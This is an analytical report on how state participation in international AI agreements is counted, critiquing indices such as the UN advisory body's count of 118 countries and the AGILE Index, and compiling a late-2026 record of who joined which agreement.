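# Measuring state participation in AI agreements, and how much it matters when few states build frontier AI

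## What counts as joining an AI agreement, and why the number of members may mislead

Researchers and officials measure state participation in AI agreements by counting the states that attended a summit, endorsed its declaration, signed or ratified a treaty, or belong to an international body. The totals become headlines, such as 90 countries supporting one text or 29 founding members of an organisation. But these totals leave out which states joined and what they promised, and whether participation has any bearing on safety depends on both.

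The difficulty is greatest for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Its developers are concentrated in the United States and China. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that many people at the February 2026 summit hoped to keep the benefits from being concentrated in a handful of companies from those two countries. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the concentration of developers to money and data, which only a few nations and large technology companies had in sufficient quantity through the end of 2024.

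An agreement's breadth is the number of states in it, or their share of all states. Its depth is how far it requires states to do what they would not have done without it. Breadth can be counted from a list of members, but depth can't be determined from the wording alone because it involves a guess about what governments would have done anyway. For example, a binding ban on something no state intended to do is a shallow agreement.

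### What there is to join

A binding treaty creates legal duties. The leading example in AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which the Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of European states, opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Parties agree to keep their public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from private companies, but each party chooses how. Much of what worries people about frontier AI falls outside these duties. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention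 would therefore mostly not apply to a powerful model still in the laboratory.

Governments that endorse a political declaration support it publicly without taking on a legal duty. The Delhi summit produced the New Delhi Declaration, and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published a list of endorsers with the text. The list includes 90 countries, among them the United States and China, plus the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. The declaration's wording is mild throughout. Endorsers "take note of" a charter on access to AI and "recognize" a collection of shared technical tools, and nearly every initiative is labeled "voluntary".

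An agreement is legally binding if the parties intended it to create legal rights and duties, whatever its title. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* gives the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong between the United Kingdom and China as an example of a declaration that is a treaty. The governments behind the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, however, did not intend it to bind them.

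UN resolutions are a third kind. Every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions are recommendations, except on the UN's own budget and internal business. The United States and China each put forward a resolution on AI, and each supported the other's. Kerry and colleagues still describe cooperation between the two governments as tentative and narrow, and say its most concrete part is about avoiding unintended conflict from autonomous weapons. When the Assembly adopts a resolution without a vote, counting every member as a supporter would credit many governments with support they never expressed.

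A state can also join a membership organisation. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to found an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among them. Members of such a body normally get a seat and a say in its decisions, but membership does not by itself restrain any developer. The aims that Xinhua reported (cooperation, and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair) are general enough for almost any government to accept.

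Technical networks are the least formal kind, and their members are often agencies rather than states. The clearest case is the group of government institutes that test advanced AI systems, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It links institutes in nine countries and the European Union, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by the UK's institute, AISI. The United States is a member, but China is not listed. The network's first guidance document advises outside evaluators on matters such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable. In their mission statement, the founders described what they "plan" and "intend" to do, but made no binding commitments. A measure of legal commitment would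 therefore score the network at zero, though it may still do more for safety than many declarations because its members do the testing.

### What each step obliges a state to do

Attending a summit does not commit a state to anything. About 118 countries took part in the Delhi summit, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), so at least 28 or so attended without endorsing the declaration. (A UN advisory body also counted 118 countries as absent from the main AI initiatives, but that figure is unrelated.) The first reports gave 88 endorsements, counting countries and organisations together, while the ministry's later list has 92 entries. A quoted count should therefore include its date and say whether it covers countries, organisations or both.

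Endorsing creates a political expectation but no legal duty. Other governments, journalists and campaigners can press a state to do what it endorsed, and some governments care about that. A government that changes its mind does not have to formally withdraw.

Most misreadings involve signatures. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules. Signature alone can bind a state if the treaty provides for it, but large multilateral treaties usually also require ratification. In that case, a signature shows only that the state is willing to continue the process. A state that has signed but not ratified a treaty on AI testing, for example, is not yet obliged to test anything. It must, however, refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

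Ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts a treaty as binding. The gap between signature and ratification gives governments time to win approval at home and pass the laws the treaty calls for. Acceptance, approval and accession (joining a treaty that others have already negotiated and signed) have the same legal effect, so a count of ratifications should include them.

A state that ratifies a treaty does not have to perform it until the treaty enters into force, which happens only after it meets its entry-into-force threshold. For the Council of Europe's convention, the threshold is five ratifications, at least three of them by the organisation's member states, followed by a wait of a little over three months. In October 2026, two years after the ceremony in Vilnius, the convention was still not in force. The Dutch government's public record of the treaty, Overheid.nl's *Council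 of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, then listed signatures by twenty states, including the United States, and by the European Union. It listed one ratification, the Union's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. Because the Union is not a member state of the Council, at least three of the four ratifications still needed had to come from states that are.

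Specialists also get this wrong. In February 2025, Kerry and colleagues wrote that the Council's 46 member states and 36 others had signed the convention, which would make 82. The dates in the Overheid.nl record show eleven signatures by then.

Two ratifications of the same treaty may also carry different obligations. Unless the treaty forbids it, states can attach reservations, which exclude or change the effect of particular provisions for themselves. The Council of Europe's convention forbids all reservations except one for federal states, but it lets parties choose how to address private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures". The European Union declared that it would meet this duty through its AI Act, which it had adopted in June 2024, before it signed the convention.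 On private companies, the convention therefore requires little that the Union was not already doing. Its immediate depth there is close to nil, though it might make those rules harder to repeal later.

Withdrawal depends first on the treaty's own terms. Any party may leave the Council of Europe's convention at any time, and the exit takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period ends. If notice is received on 10 January, the state's obligations end on 1 May. If a treaty has no exit clause, the United Nations' Vienna Convention lets a state withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give twelve months' notice. Withdrawal ends future duties but does not undo what the treaty has already brought about. A frontier developer can do a great deal in three months, so a record of participation should include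 the notice period.

### Voice and reach

People use participation counts to answer two different questions, and much confusion comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to the other.

One concern is who has a voice in making the rules. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a paradox: frameworks for AI governance have multiplied, yet only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant of them. A simple count of members suits this concern because it gives each state equal weight. A state with no AI developers has as good a claim to be heard as any other, since its citizens will live with the results. But the count is crude, because a state that only endorsed the finished text adds as much to the total as one that drafted it, even though the endorsing state had less of a voice.

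It also matters whether the rules reach the activity that creates the danger. If the danger comes from training and running frontier systems, the rules have to bind the states where companies do this, but a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. Rules that become international custom are an exception, but custom usually forms slowly and requires wide acceptance, so it would be rash to rely on it against the wishes of the states with the most at stake. Kerry and colleagues argue that no broader consensus on military AI is possible unless the United States and China agree first.

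They also see a tension between breadth and depth, because close allies can cooperate most deeply and a wider group of countries has less common ground to build on. That is a reason to be wary of a long membership list, though it doesn't follow that short lists are better. They want governance to involve as many participants as an effective outcome needs, and they expect the set of relevant countries to change if more countries learn to build on openly available models, so a state that adds nothing to an agreement's reach today may do so later.

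### Ten states, two builders

A hypothetical example shows how widely measures of participation can differ. Suppose the world has ten states, A to J. Companies in A have 60 per cent of frontier AI capability, companies in B have 40 per cent, and the other eight states have none. States C to J conclude a treaty that forbids training any frontier system that has not passed an outside safety test, and all eight ratify it and comply.

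The agreement's breadth is 80 per cent. Capability-weighted coverage measures its reach as the share of the world's AI capability located in member states. Here that share is zero, so every frontier system continues to be trained as before.

| Agreement | Members | Breadth | Capability-weighted coverage | Duty on builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing treaty without the builders | C to J | 80% | 0% | None |
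| Testing treaty between the builders | A and B | 20% | 100% | Testing before training |
| Declaration in favour of testing | A to J | 100% | 100% | None |

The treaty between A and B, by contrast, covers all the dangerous activity but excludes eight states whose people are exposed to the same risk. The declaration gets full marks in both columns but changes nothing, because its depth is zero. The New Delhi Declaration is close to this case. Any assessment of an agreement's coverage should therefore also assess its depth.

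Eight members out of ten would be decent evidence of a treaty's reach if states joined at random, but it is weaker evidence when they choose whether to join. Of the 45 possible groups of eight, 28 include both builders, A and B, 16 include one, and only one includes neither. However, C to J give up almost nothing by joining, since the treaty forbids what none of them does, while A and B would give up a great deal. The stricter the treaty, the more likely it is that the states that stay out are the builders.

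The eight-state treaty still has some value. It would bind C if companies there ever became able to build frontier systems, and the eight may have something that A and B need, such as chips or customers. But both claims need separate evidence, because the 80 per cent figure doesn't support either of them.

### The order of work

It is best to build or judge a measure of participation in a fixed order. The first step is to count the participating states, recording attendance, endorsement, signature and ratification separately. The second is to weight the members by their share of frontier capability. The third is to ask whether breadth matters for the risk in question, because for some risks every additional state helps and for others only a few do. The fourth, which depends on that answer, is to look for the minimum effective coalition, the smallest group of states whose compliance achieves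 the agreement's aim whatever the others do. The last is to choose a membership rule that fits the coalition. In the ten-state world, a treaty that enters into force once any eight states have ratified could start without A or B. A treaty that names A and B as required members could not, but it would give each of them a veto.

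## What the existing datasets and indices measure

Several organisations have tried to measure how far states take part in the international governance of AI. They count different agreements, so their headline results can seem contradictory and still be correct. One count, from September 2024, found 118 countries outside every initiative in its sample. An index published ten months later found all 40 of its countries taking part.

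### The figure of 118 countries

The 118 comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The body's members, experts serving in a personal capacity, took seven initiatives from outside the UN and counted how many of them each country had joined:

- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income economies (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20, a forum of large economies (2019)
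- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention on AI (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the ministers' statement of the G7, a forum of seven rich democracies (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the AI safety summit in the United Kingdom (2023)
- the ministerial declaration from the follow-up summit in Seoul (2024)

A country gets one point for each, with no weights, so scores run from zero to seven.

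| Initiatives joined | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 23 | 21 | 118 |

The row covers all 193 UN member states, of which only 75 had joined anything. The 31 countries with three or more points hold 144 of the 211 points awarded, or about two-thirds. Participation is also uneven across regions. The 118 countries with no points include 48 of the 54 African countries, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one of the 23 in Eastern Europe and none of the 29 in the group of Western European and other states.

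The seven countries with full marks are the members of the G7: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only G7 members can endorse a G7 statement, so no more than seven countries could have received full marks. The two countries with six points must be missing only that statement, so nine countries would have full marks if it were excluded.

A zero is also ambiguous, because most governments had no way to join the G7 or G20 texts. The 118 include both governments that declined an offer and governments that never received one. This distinction hardly matters for a complaint about who gets a voice, since a country that wasn't invited has no voice either. But the figure is not evidence that 118 governments are unwilling to accept rules on AI.

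The seven items also record different acts. Six record whether a government endorsed a text, while the Council of Europe item records whether it had a seat in the group drafting the convention. A seat gives a government influence over the wording but commits it to nothing. Counting signatures instead would have changed the scores a good deal, because only nine states and the European Union signed the convention when it opened in September 2024. Counting seats probably also explains why almost no European country scored zero.

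The body also decided not to count a country as a participant merely because it belongs to the European Union or the African Union. This is reasonable for measuring who takes part in person, but it would mislead in a measure of legal reach, because one signature by the European Union can matter to 27 countries.

### How the omitted UN texts produce the number

In a footnote, the UN High-level Advisory Body listed the three texts it had left out. One is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the member states of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, adopted in 2021. The other two are General Assembly resolutions from 2024, one on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development (78/265) and one on international cooperation to build AI capacity (78/311).

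If the body had credited every UN member with either resolution, the count of 118 countries would have fallen to zero without any government acting differently. Adding all three texts would have raised nearly every country's score by about the same amount, so the gap between the G7 and the rest would have stayed close to seven points even with the count at zero.

There is a good case for leaving out the UN items. Including items that every country has doesn't show how countries differ, and the General Assembly's two are weak evidence of support because it adopted them without a vote. But the count of 118 countries then covers only non-UN initiatives, and it has to be reported with that qualifier. It would be false to say that 118 countries take no part in AI governance.

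The number is also out of date. In 2026, 90 countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Only 75 countries were in at least one of the seven initiatives, so even if all of them endorsed the declaration, about 15 of the other 118 must have done so too, and probably more did.

The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, repeats the advisory body's 2024 count in a chart with the same categories and the same 118 countries at zero. The chart's source line and the text beside it credit the advisory body's report, so a writer who cites both reports is citing one measurement twice.

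UNCTAD changed some of the labels when it redrew the chart. In its discussion of the chart, it calls the seven initiatives "major international" and drops the words "non-United Nations", though it describes the UN's own texts in a separate section. In a summary table, it replaces the G7 statement with the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a wider circle of governments that support the G7's work on advanced AI. Many states outside the G7 belong to the Friends Group, so a researcher who rebuilt the count from that table would get a different result.

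UNCTAD also concludes that the initiatives are "largely driven by" G7 members, but the count can't show this because it doesn't cover who proposed or drafted what. It shows that all seven governments took part in every initiative, partly because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement.

### An index in which everyone takes part

*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores 40 countries on 43 indicators of AI development and governance. It reports that all 40 take part in global AI governance mechanisms and that France, Japan and South Korea take part in every mechanism it covers.

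The list of mechanisms is in the appendix. There are nine:

- UNESCO's 2021 recommendation
- the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024
- the G20 AI principles
- the Bletchley Declaration
- the Seoul ministerial statement
- the statement from the 2025 summit in Paris
- the 2023 call to action from REAIM, a series of summits on military AI
- REAIM's 2024 blueprint for action
- the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in 2024

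A separate indicator records whether a country is a participating member of the international committee that writes AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42.

Two of the nine items are UN texts with almost universal support. Zeng and colleagues found that every country in the sample except the United States and Israel had signed the UNESCO recommendation, and every country except Russia had signed the Global Digital Compact. ("Signed" is loose, since UNESCO's members adopted the recommendation together.) No country is missing from both, so all 40 have at least one point regardless of the other seven items. The advisory body left out the universal texts and found that 118 countries had joined none of the initiatives it counted.

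The top of the ranking also depends on which agreements are on the list. Singapore can't get full marks, however active it is, because only G20 members can earn the point for the G20 principles. The United States loses a point on the UNESCO text, which covers ethics across all uses of AI and has little to do with testing frontier systems.

How the nine items become a score is less clear. The appendix sets out exact rules for some indicators: a country with a national AI strategy gets 100 points, for example, and a country without one gets zero. It has no such rule for participation. The general method standardises raw data with this formula, then cuts off results below 0 or above 100:

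score = 25 × (country's value − average) ÷ spread + 50

Suppose the average country has joined six mechanisms and the standard deviation is two. A country that has joined eight then scores 75. If other countries join more mechanisms and the average rises to seven while the standard deviation stays at two, its score drops to 62.5 even though it hasn't left any. If Zeng and colleagues treat participation this way, the score measures a country's position relative to the other 39, so a lower score doesn't show that the country has withdrawn from anything. The figures are also harder to reproduce because the appendix calls the divisor the variance, while scores of this kind normally use the standard deviation. Using the variance in this example would mean dividing by four instead of two.

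Participation also has very little influence on a country's overall rank, so the overall ranking should not be used as a ranking of participation. The index averages indicators into 17 dimensions, dimensions into four pillars and pillars into a total. The nine mechanisms make up half of one dimension, which is one of seven in its pillar, and the pillar is a quarter of the total. The mechanisms therefore account for 1/56 of the final score, or less than 2 per cent. China ranked first overall in 2025 and the United States second, and Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall mainly to the repeal of an executive order on AI.

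### Governments, companies and scientists in one total

An earlier index from the same research group, *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), covers 40 countries and devotes one of its six pillars to international participation. The pillar counts participation by states together with participation by other actors. Five of its ten activities involve governments: the Bletchley and Seoul texts, the two REAIM documents and the first meeting of the safety institutes' network.

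The other five involve companies, academics and civil society: the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit, and three meetings of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from different countries. The scoring rule adds up a country's activities, then repeatedly standardises the totals to spread out countries with similar scores.

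The sum hides who did the participating, as five rows of the published table show.

| Country | Government activities (of 5) | Other activities (of 5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| France | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| South Korea | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| China | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Japan | 5 | 1 | 6 |

China, France and South Korea tie at seven. The French and South Korean governments joined all five agreements open to governments, while the Chinese government joined only two, the Bletchley Declaration and the 2023 call to action on military AI. Chinese scientists and companies account for the rest of China's total. Including them is valuable for studying scientific contact between rival countries, but it greatly overstates China's participation as a state, because a scientist's signature doesn't commit a government. To measure state participation, it is better to use only the five government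 columns.

Counting only the government columns changes the main result, raising the number of countries with no activity from five to 15. The five with no activity in the full table are Argentina, Denmark, Malaysia, Peru and Thailand. The other ten, which include Norway, Russia, South Africa and Sweden, each have a single mark in the full table, for the statement on extinction risk. Six countries have all five government marks: France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

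The choice of which agreements to count can change a country's rank even if its policies stay the same. The United States is the only country with a perfect ten in this index, but it ranks behind France, Japan and South Korea in the later AGILE Index, partly because that index includes the UNESCO recommendation.

The table also shows that China can have scored at most five out of seven in the UN advisory body's count, because it is not in the G7 and did not endorse the Seoul ministerial text. The United States scored seven. The count gives this difference the same weight as it would between any other two countries, although frontier developers are concentrated in these two.

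### Joining bodies and working together

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, is the most recent assessment and comes closest to measuring what states do after they join an agreement. It assessed 24 countries on their readiness to deal with the risks of frontier AI. The sample has 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income ones (including China and Brazil) and three poorer ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). Researchers searched public records up to 31 August 2026 and gave each country a tier (S, A, B, C or D) on each of 22 indicators.

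Indicator 6.1 covers participation in international mechanisms. It consists of six yes-or-no tests:

1. The country belongs to a specialist international body on AI safety or governance.
2. It has taken part in AI governance through the UN, the OECD, UNESCO or a similar organisation since 2024.
3. It is a participating member of the ISO/IEC committee on AI standards.
4. It has signed an international joint statement or similar document on AI.
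5. It takes part in joint evaluations of AI systems, or shares methods for them.
6. It has hosted an international conference or summit on AI governance since 2024.

The top tier, S, requires all six tests. Tier A requires tests 2 and 3 plus at least one of tests 1, 5 and 6. Tier B requires test 2 plus at least one of tests 1, 3, 4 and 6. Tier C requires at least one of tests 2, 3 and 4, and the remaining countries fall into tier D. The World Internet Conference treats S and A as "relatively stable arrangements", and 14 of the 24 countries are in one of those two tiers.

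Tiers have an advantage over a simple sum, because a country can't make up for missing the essentials by collecting many minor points. The choice of essentials therefore matters a great deal, and under these rules the essential is a seat on the standards committee. Without that seat, a country would get no higher than B, even if it belonged to the network of safety institutes, signed every declaration and helped run joint tests of frontier models. Another country could reach A with the seat, some activity at the UN and one conference, without signing any declarations or taking part in any tests.

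A country that meets only tests 2 and 5, and so takes part in joint evaluations, is placed in tier C. If it had signed a joint statement instead, it would be in tier B. Few countries are likely to have that profile, but anyone who borrows the scheme should correct this anomaly, since testing systems together requires more of a government than signing a statement does.

Indicator 6.2 measures cross-border cooperation on risks. The score is based on whether a country's computer emergency team belongs to an international network, and whether the country has an agreement with another to share information about AI risks, has issued joint warnings or guidance with foreign institutions, and has taken part in multinational exercises that include AI scenarios. Belonging to the emergency network earns only tier C. Tier A requires an exercise and either an agreement or a joint warning, and tier S requires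 all three.

Seven of the 24 countries reached the top two tiers on 6.2 (cross-border sharing and exercises), half as many as on 6.1 (participation). At least seven countries therefore did well on participation but not on sharing and exercises. This is good evidence that counting memberships overstates practical cooperation. It is weaker evidence about depth, because governments might have held some of these exercises anyway.

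The World Internet Conference publishes results for each indicator and does not combine them into country totals or rankings. This makes the assessment harder to summarize in a headline but more useful to researchers, who can use indicators 6.1 and 6.2 without accepting someone else's weights for the other 20.

Its main weakness is the evidence. The researchers counted only what they could find in public sources, and they acknowledge that an arrangement they didn't find may still exist. Governments keep some security cooperation secret, so 6.2 may understate what happens. The researchers also chose the 24 countries partly because information about them was available, and they warn against applying the results to other countries, so "14 of 24" can't be used to estimate a share of all countries.

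### Partial measures and policy databases

Some research measures participation even though that is not its subject. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied domestic rules in the European Union and 19 jurisdictions without a frontier developer. They recorded individual provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of these four areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. None of the 19 jurisdictions outside the European Union legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

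Schwab and colleagues also gave each jurisdiction except the European Union a composite score, to check that their sample covered a wide range. One of the score's six parts measures participation in international AI governance. It averages three numbers: 10 for membership of the Global Partnership on AI, 10 for being a Friend of the Hiroshima Process, and a score out of 10 for engagement in the summits in the United Kingdom, Seoul, Paris and India. The United Kingdom scores highest on this part, at 9.29, and Taiwan lowest, at zero.

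The two memberships account for up to two-thirds of the score. A jurisdiction with neither can't get above 3.33, even with a perfect summit record, which is why the United Arab Emirates has 1.07 and South Africa 0.33. Unlike the other sources, the summit score depends on a judgement about how to treat refusals. A government that attended the Paris summit but declined to sign its statement gets 3 points, compared with 4 for a signatory, on the grounds that some governments refused for stated reasons and were still engaged. This is sensible for measuring engagement, but it would be a mistake for measuring commitment, where a refusal should earn no points.

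Taiwan has a recorded participation of zero. Schwab and colleagues kept the zero in the data because exclusion from many international processes is a real constraint on Taiwan. Yet Taiwan has its own AI rules, and its semiconductor industry has the largest market value in the sample, so it can still matter to any agreement that depends on chips.

The AI and Democratic Values Index, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), rates national AI policies against democratic and ethical standards on a scale that runs to 12. According to Zeng and colleagues, a recent edition added a measure on the Council of Europe's treaty. That measure relates to participation, but the total mostly reflects how a country governs AI at home, so Schwab and colleagues used the index as an indicator of democracy and governance capacity and left it out of their participation score. The Latin American Artificial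 Intelligence Index has the same limitation, since international engagement is only one part of it. A table of initiatives, such as the one from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), can help a researcher find candidates to count, but the researcher still has to decide which ones belong in the measure.

Databases of national policies are even further from measuring participation. The Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, maintains one, and the OECD's AI Policy Navigator has profiles of 89 states. They mainly record what a government does at home, such as passing a law or publishing a strategy. Participation is a link between a state and an agreement or body, so domestic policy and participation can't be inferred from each other. Taiwan would have entries in a policy database even though its participation score is zero, and a government could endorse every declaration without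 passing any law.

Counting the entries would be a poor measure even of domestic policy, because a vague strategy would count the same as a binding statute. Schwab and colleagues point out that inventories like the OECD's often record which instruments exist and their status, but not what duties they impose, on whom, or with what legal force. Policy databases are still useful later for judging depth, because they help show what a state already required before it joined an agreement.

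### The sources compared

The table leaves out the sources in which participation is only an ingredient of a broader rating, and the policy databases.

| Source | Sample | What counts as participation | Scoring rule | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN High-level Advisory Body | 193 countries | Seven non-UN initiatives | One point each | 7 countries in all, 118 in none | Includes texts most states could not join |
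| UNCTAD | Same | Same | Same | Same | Not a separate measurement |
| Zeng and colleagues | 40 countries | Nine mechanisms, plus a standards committee | No specific rule given | All take part; France, Japan and South Korea highest | Two near-universal texts guarantee that all take part |
| *Global Index for AI Safety* | 40 countries | Ten activities, five of them governmental | Sum, then standardised | United States in all ten; five countries in none | Credits states with acts of companies and scientists |
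| World Internet Conference | 24 countries | Six tests of participation; four of cross-border work | Five tiers, no country totals | 14 in top two tiers for participation, 7 for cross-border work | Relies on public evidence; a standards seat is essential |
| Schwab and colleagues | 19 jurisdictions | Two memberships and four summits | Average of three scores | From 0 (Taiwan) to 9.29 (United Kingdom) | Leaves out the United States and China by design |

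None of these scores gives more weight to states with frontier developers, and none distinguishes signature from ratification.

The sources are less independent than the number of rows suggests. UNCTAD's row repeats the one above it. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, leads the AGILE Index and wrote the foreword to the *Global Index for AI Safety*. He also co-leads the World Internet Conference's programme on AI safety with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and was a member of the UN advisory body. Agreement among these sources would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement among four separate teams. But their headline results differ sharply, which suggests that the choice of items affects the numbers more than any view the authors share.

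Each producer also has a stake in the subject. The UN High-level Advisory Body recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and an AI office, all under the UN, and its case is stronger if many countries are outside the non-UN initiatives. UNCTAD argues for giving developing countries more influence over AI. These interests help explain why the counts cover only non-UN initiatives and give prominence to the countries that belong to none of them, though they don't make the arithmetic wrong.

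Chinese national and Beijing city research programmes funded the AGILE Index, which moved China ahead of the United States in 2025, so its overall ranking deserves close examination. Its participation result doesn't obviously favour China, since three other countries score highest on that measure. The World Internet Conference is based in Beijing, and the contributors to its assessment include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, alongside foreign researchers and the British Standards Institution. The assessment gives countries credit for hosting conferences, which deserves some scepticism because the World Internet Conference organises international gatherings and recommends itself as a place for countries to exchange experience.

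Schwab and colleagues work with Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society, which helps run a campaign for international "red lines" on AI. They have an interest in showing that countries without frontier developers can do something useful. But their participation score has little bearing on that argument, and they publish its formula, so readers who disagree with the weights can change them.

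## Compiling a current record of which states have joined what

No published index tracks signature and ratification separately or covers the agreements of late 2026, so anyone who needs to know which states are in which AI agreements today has to compile the record. The record is easiest to correct if it stores what each state did rather than a score. Each line lists one state, one agreement, the act (attended, endorsed, signed, ratified or became a member), its date, the end date if the state has left, and the source. Readers can filter the lines to get totals, and can change a coding choice they disagree with without collecting the data again.

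### Choosing agreements and coding entries

Any list of AI agreements has to leave some out. The UN's new scientific panel on AI found over 40 types of governance instrument worldwide, according to *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House. A workable rule is to include an agreement if its members are governments, AI is its main subject, and there is a public record of who has joined. This rule excludes company pledges and scientists' statements, which raised China's total in the *Global Index for AI Safety*.

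The record should also show whether each agreement was open to any state, only to invited states, or only to a closed group such as the G7. Otherwise, a zero could mean either that a state declined to join or that it couldn't, as in the UN advisory body's count. Each agreement's subject should be listed too, because someone measuring participation in safety agreements may want to filter out those on other subjects. For example, the Pax Silica texts are about AI supply chains and the REAIM texts are about military uses, so neither has much to do with testing frontier systems.

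Signature and ratification belong in separate fields. If a signature earns half a point and a ratification earns a full point, a treaty with 20 signatures but no ratifications scores the same as a treaty with ten ratifications, although no state has to carry out the first one. If a single number is unavoidable, it is better to count ratifications for treaties and endorsements for declarations, and not to add the two together.

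The European Union (EU) causes some of the largest counting errors. *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 57 countries and the EU as members of the Friends Group. The 57 include all 27 EU member states. The group therefore has 57 states, or 58 entries. The count is 31 if the EU stands in for its member states, and 84 if someone counts those 27 states twice.

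For a declaration, it makes sense to count the states that acted in their own name and put "and the EU" beside the number. A declaration creates no legal duty, so the EU has none to pass on to its members. But when the EU concludes a treaty, its founding treaties make that agreement binding on its member states too. Only the EU had ratified the Council of Europe's convention by October 2026. A record should therefore show both that zero states had joined by their own act and that 27 will be bound through the EU once the convention is in force, as far as its subject falls within the EU's powers.

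Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains, has the same problem. The European Commission signed its declaration on behalf of the European Union, according to the Commission's June announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By August the declaration had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington technology think tank ITIF. If that count includes the Union, at most 24 of the signatories are countries.

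When a state withdraws, the coder should add an end date rather than delete the entry, so that last year's total can still be reproduced. Only a formal act should count as withdrawal, because governments often lose interest in an agreement without leaving it. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024 under President Biden. The Trump administration has since turned against international governance of AI, but the signature was still on the record in October 2026. Removing it would mean guessing at a legal intention. The coder can instead apply the Vienna Convention's test of whether the state has made clear that it does not intend to become a party.

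Texts that the UN General Assembly adopts without a vote should go in a separate column, outside the headline total. In August 2025, the Assembly approved a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States strongly opposed multilateral governance of AI at a Security Council debate the following month, the day before the dialogue's launch. Counting every UN member as a supporter in August would therefore have misrepresented the US position.

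Recorded votes are much better evidence, since each government has to take a side. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members, and the United States was one of the two against. The record can list each state's vote.

Finally, the record needs a fixed list of states, usually the UN's 193 members. The Holy See endorsed the Paris summit's statement but is not a UN member. It can stay in the record as long as percentages of the 193 exclude it.

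### The record in December 2026

The last column of the table grades the figures. "Official" means the figure comes from the body itself or a government record, and "reported" means it comes from the press or a think tank. "Recheck" means the figure is the usually quoted total from around the time of adoption, which should be checked against the host's current list before use. The months of the four AI summits come from *Economic Diplomacy*, by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

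| Agreement | Date | Legal status | States | United States | China | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI principles | May 2019, revised 2024 | Recommendation, not binding | 38 members and 10 others | In | Out | Official; the 10 reported |
| Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group | May 2024 | Voluntary group | 65 and the EU (March 2026) | In | Out | Official |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Political declaration | 28 and the EU | In | In | Recheck |
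| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | Political declaration | 27 and the EU | In | Out | Recheck |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Political declaration | 58, the EU and the African Union Commission | Out | In | Recheck |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Political declaration | 90 and the EU | In | In | Official |
| Council of Europe convention | Opened September 2024 | Treaty, not in force | 20 and the EU signed; only the EU ratified (October 2026) | Signed | Out | Official |
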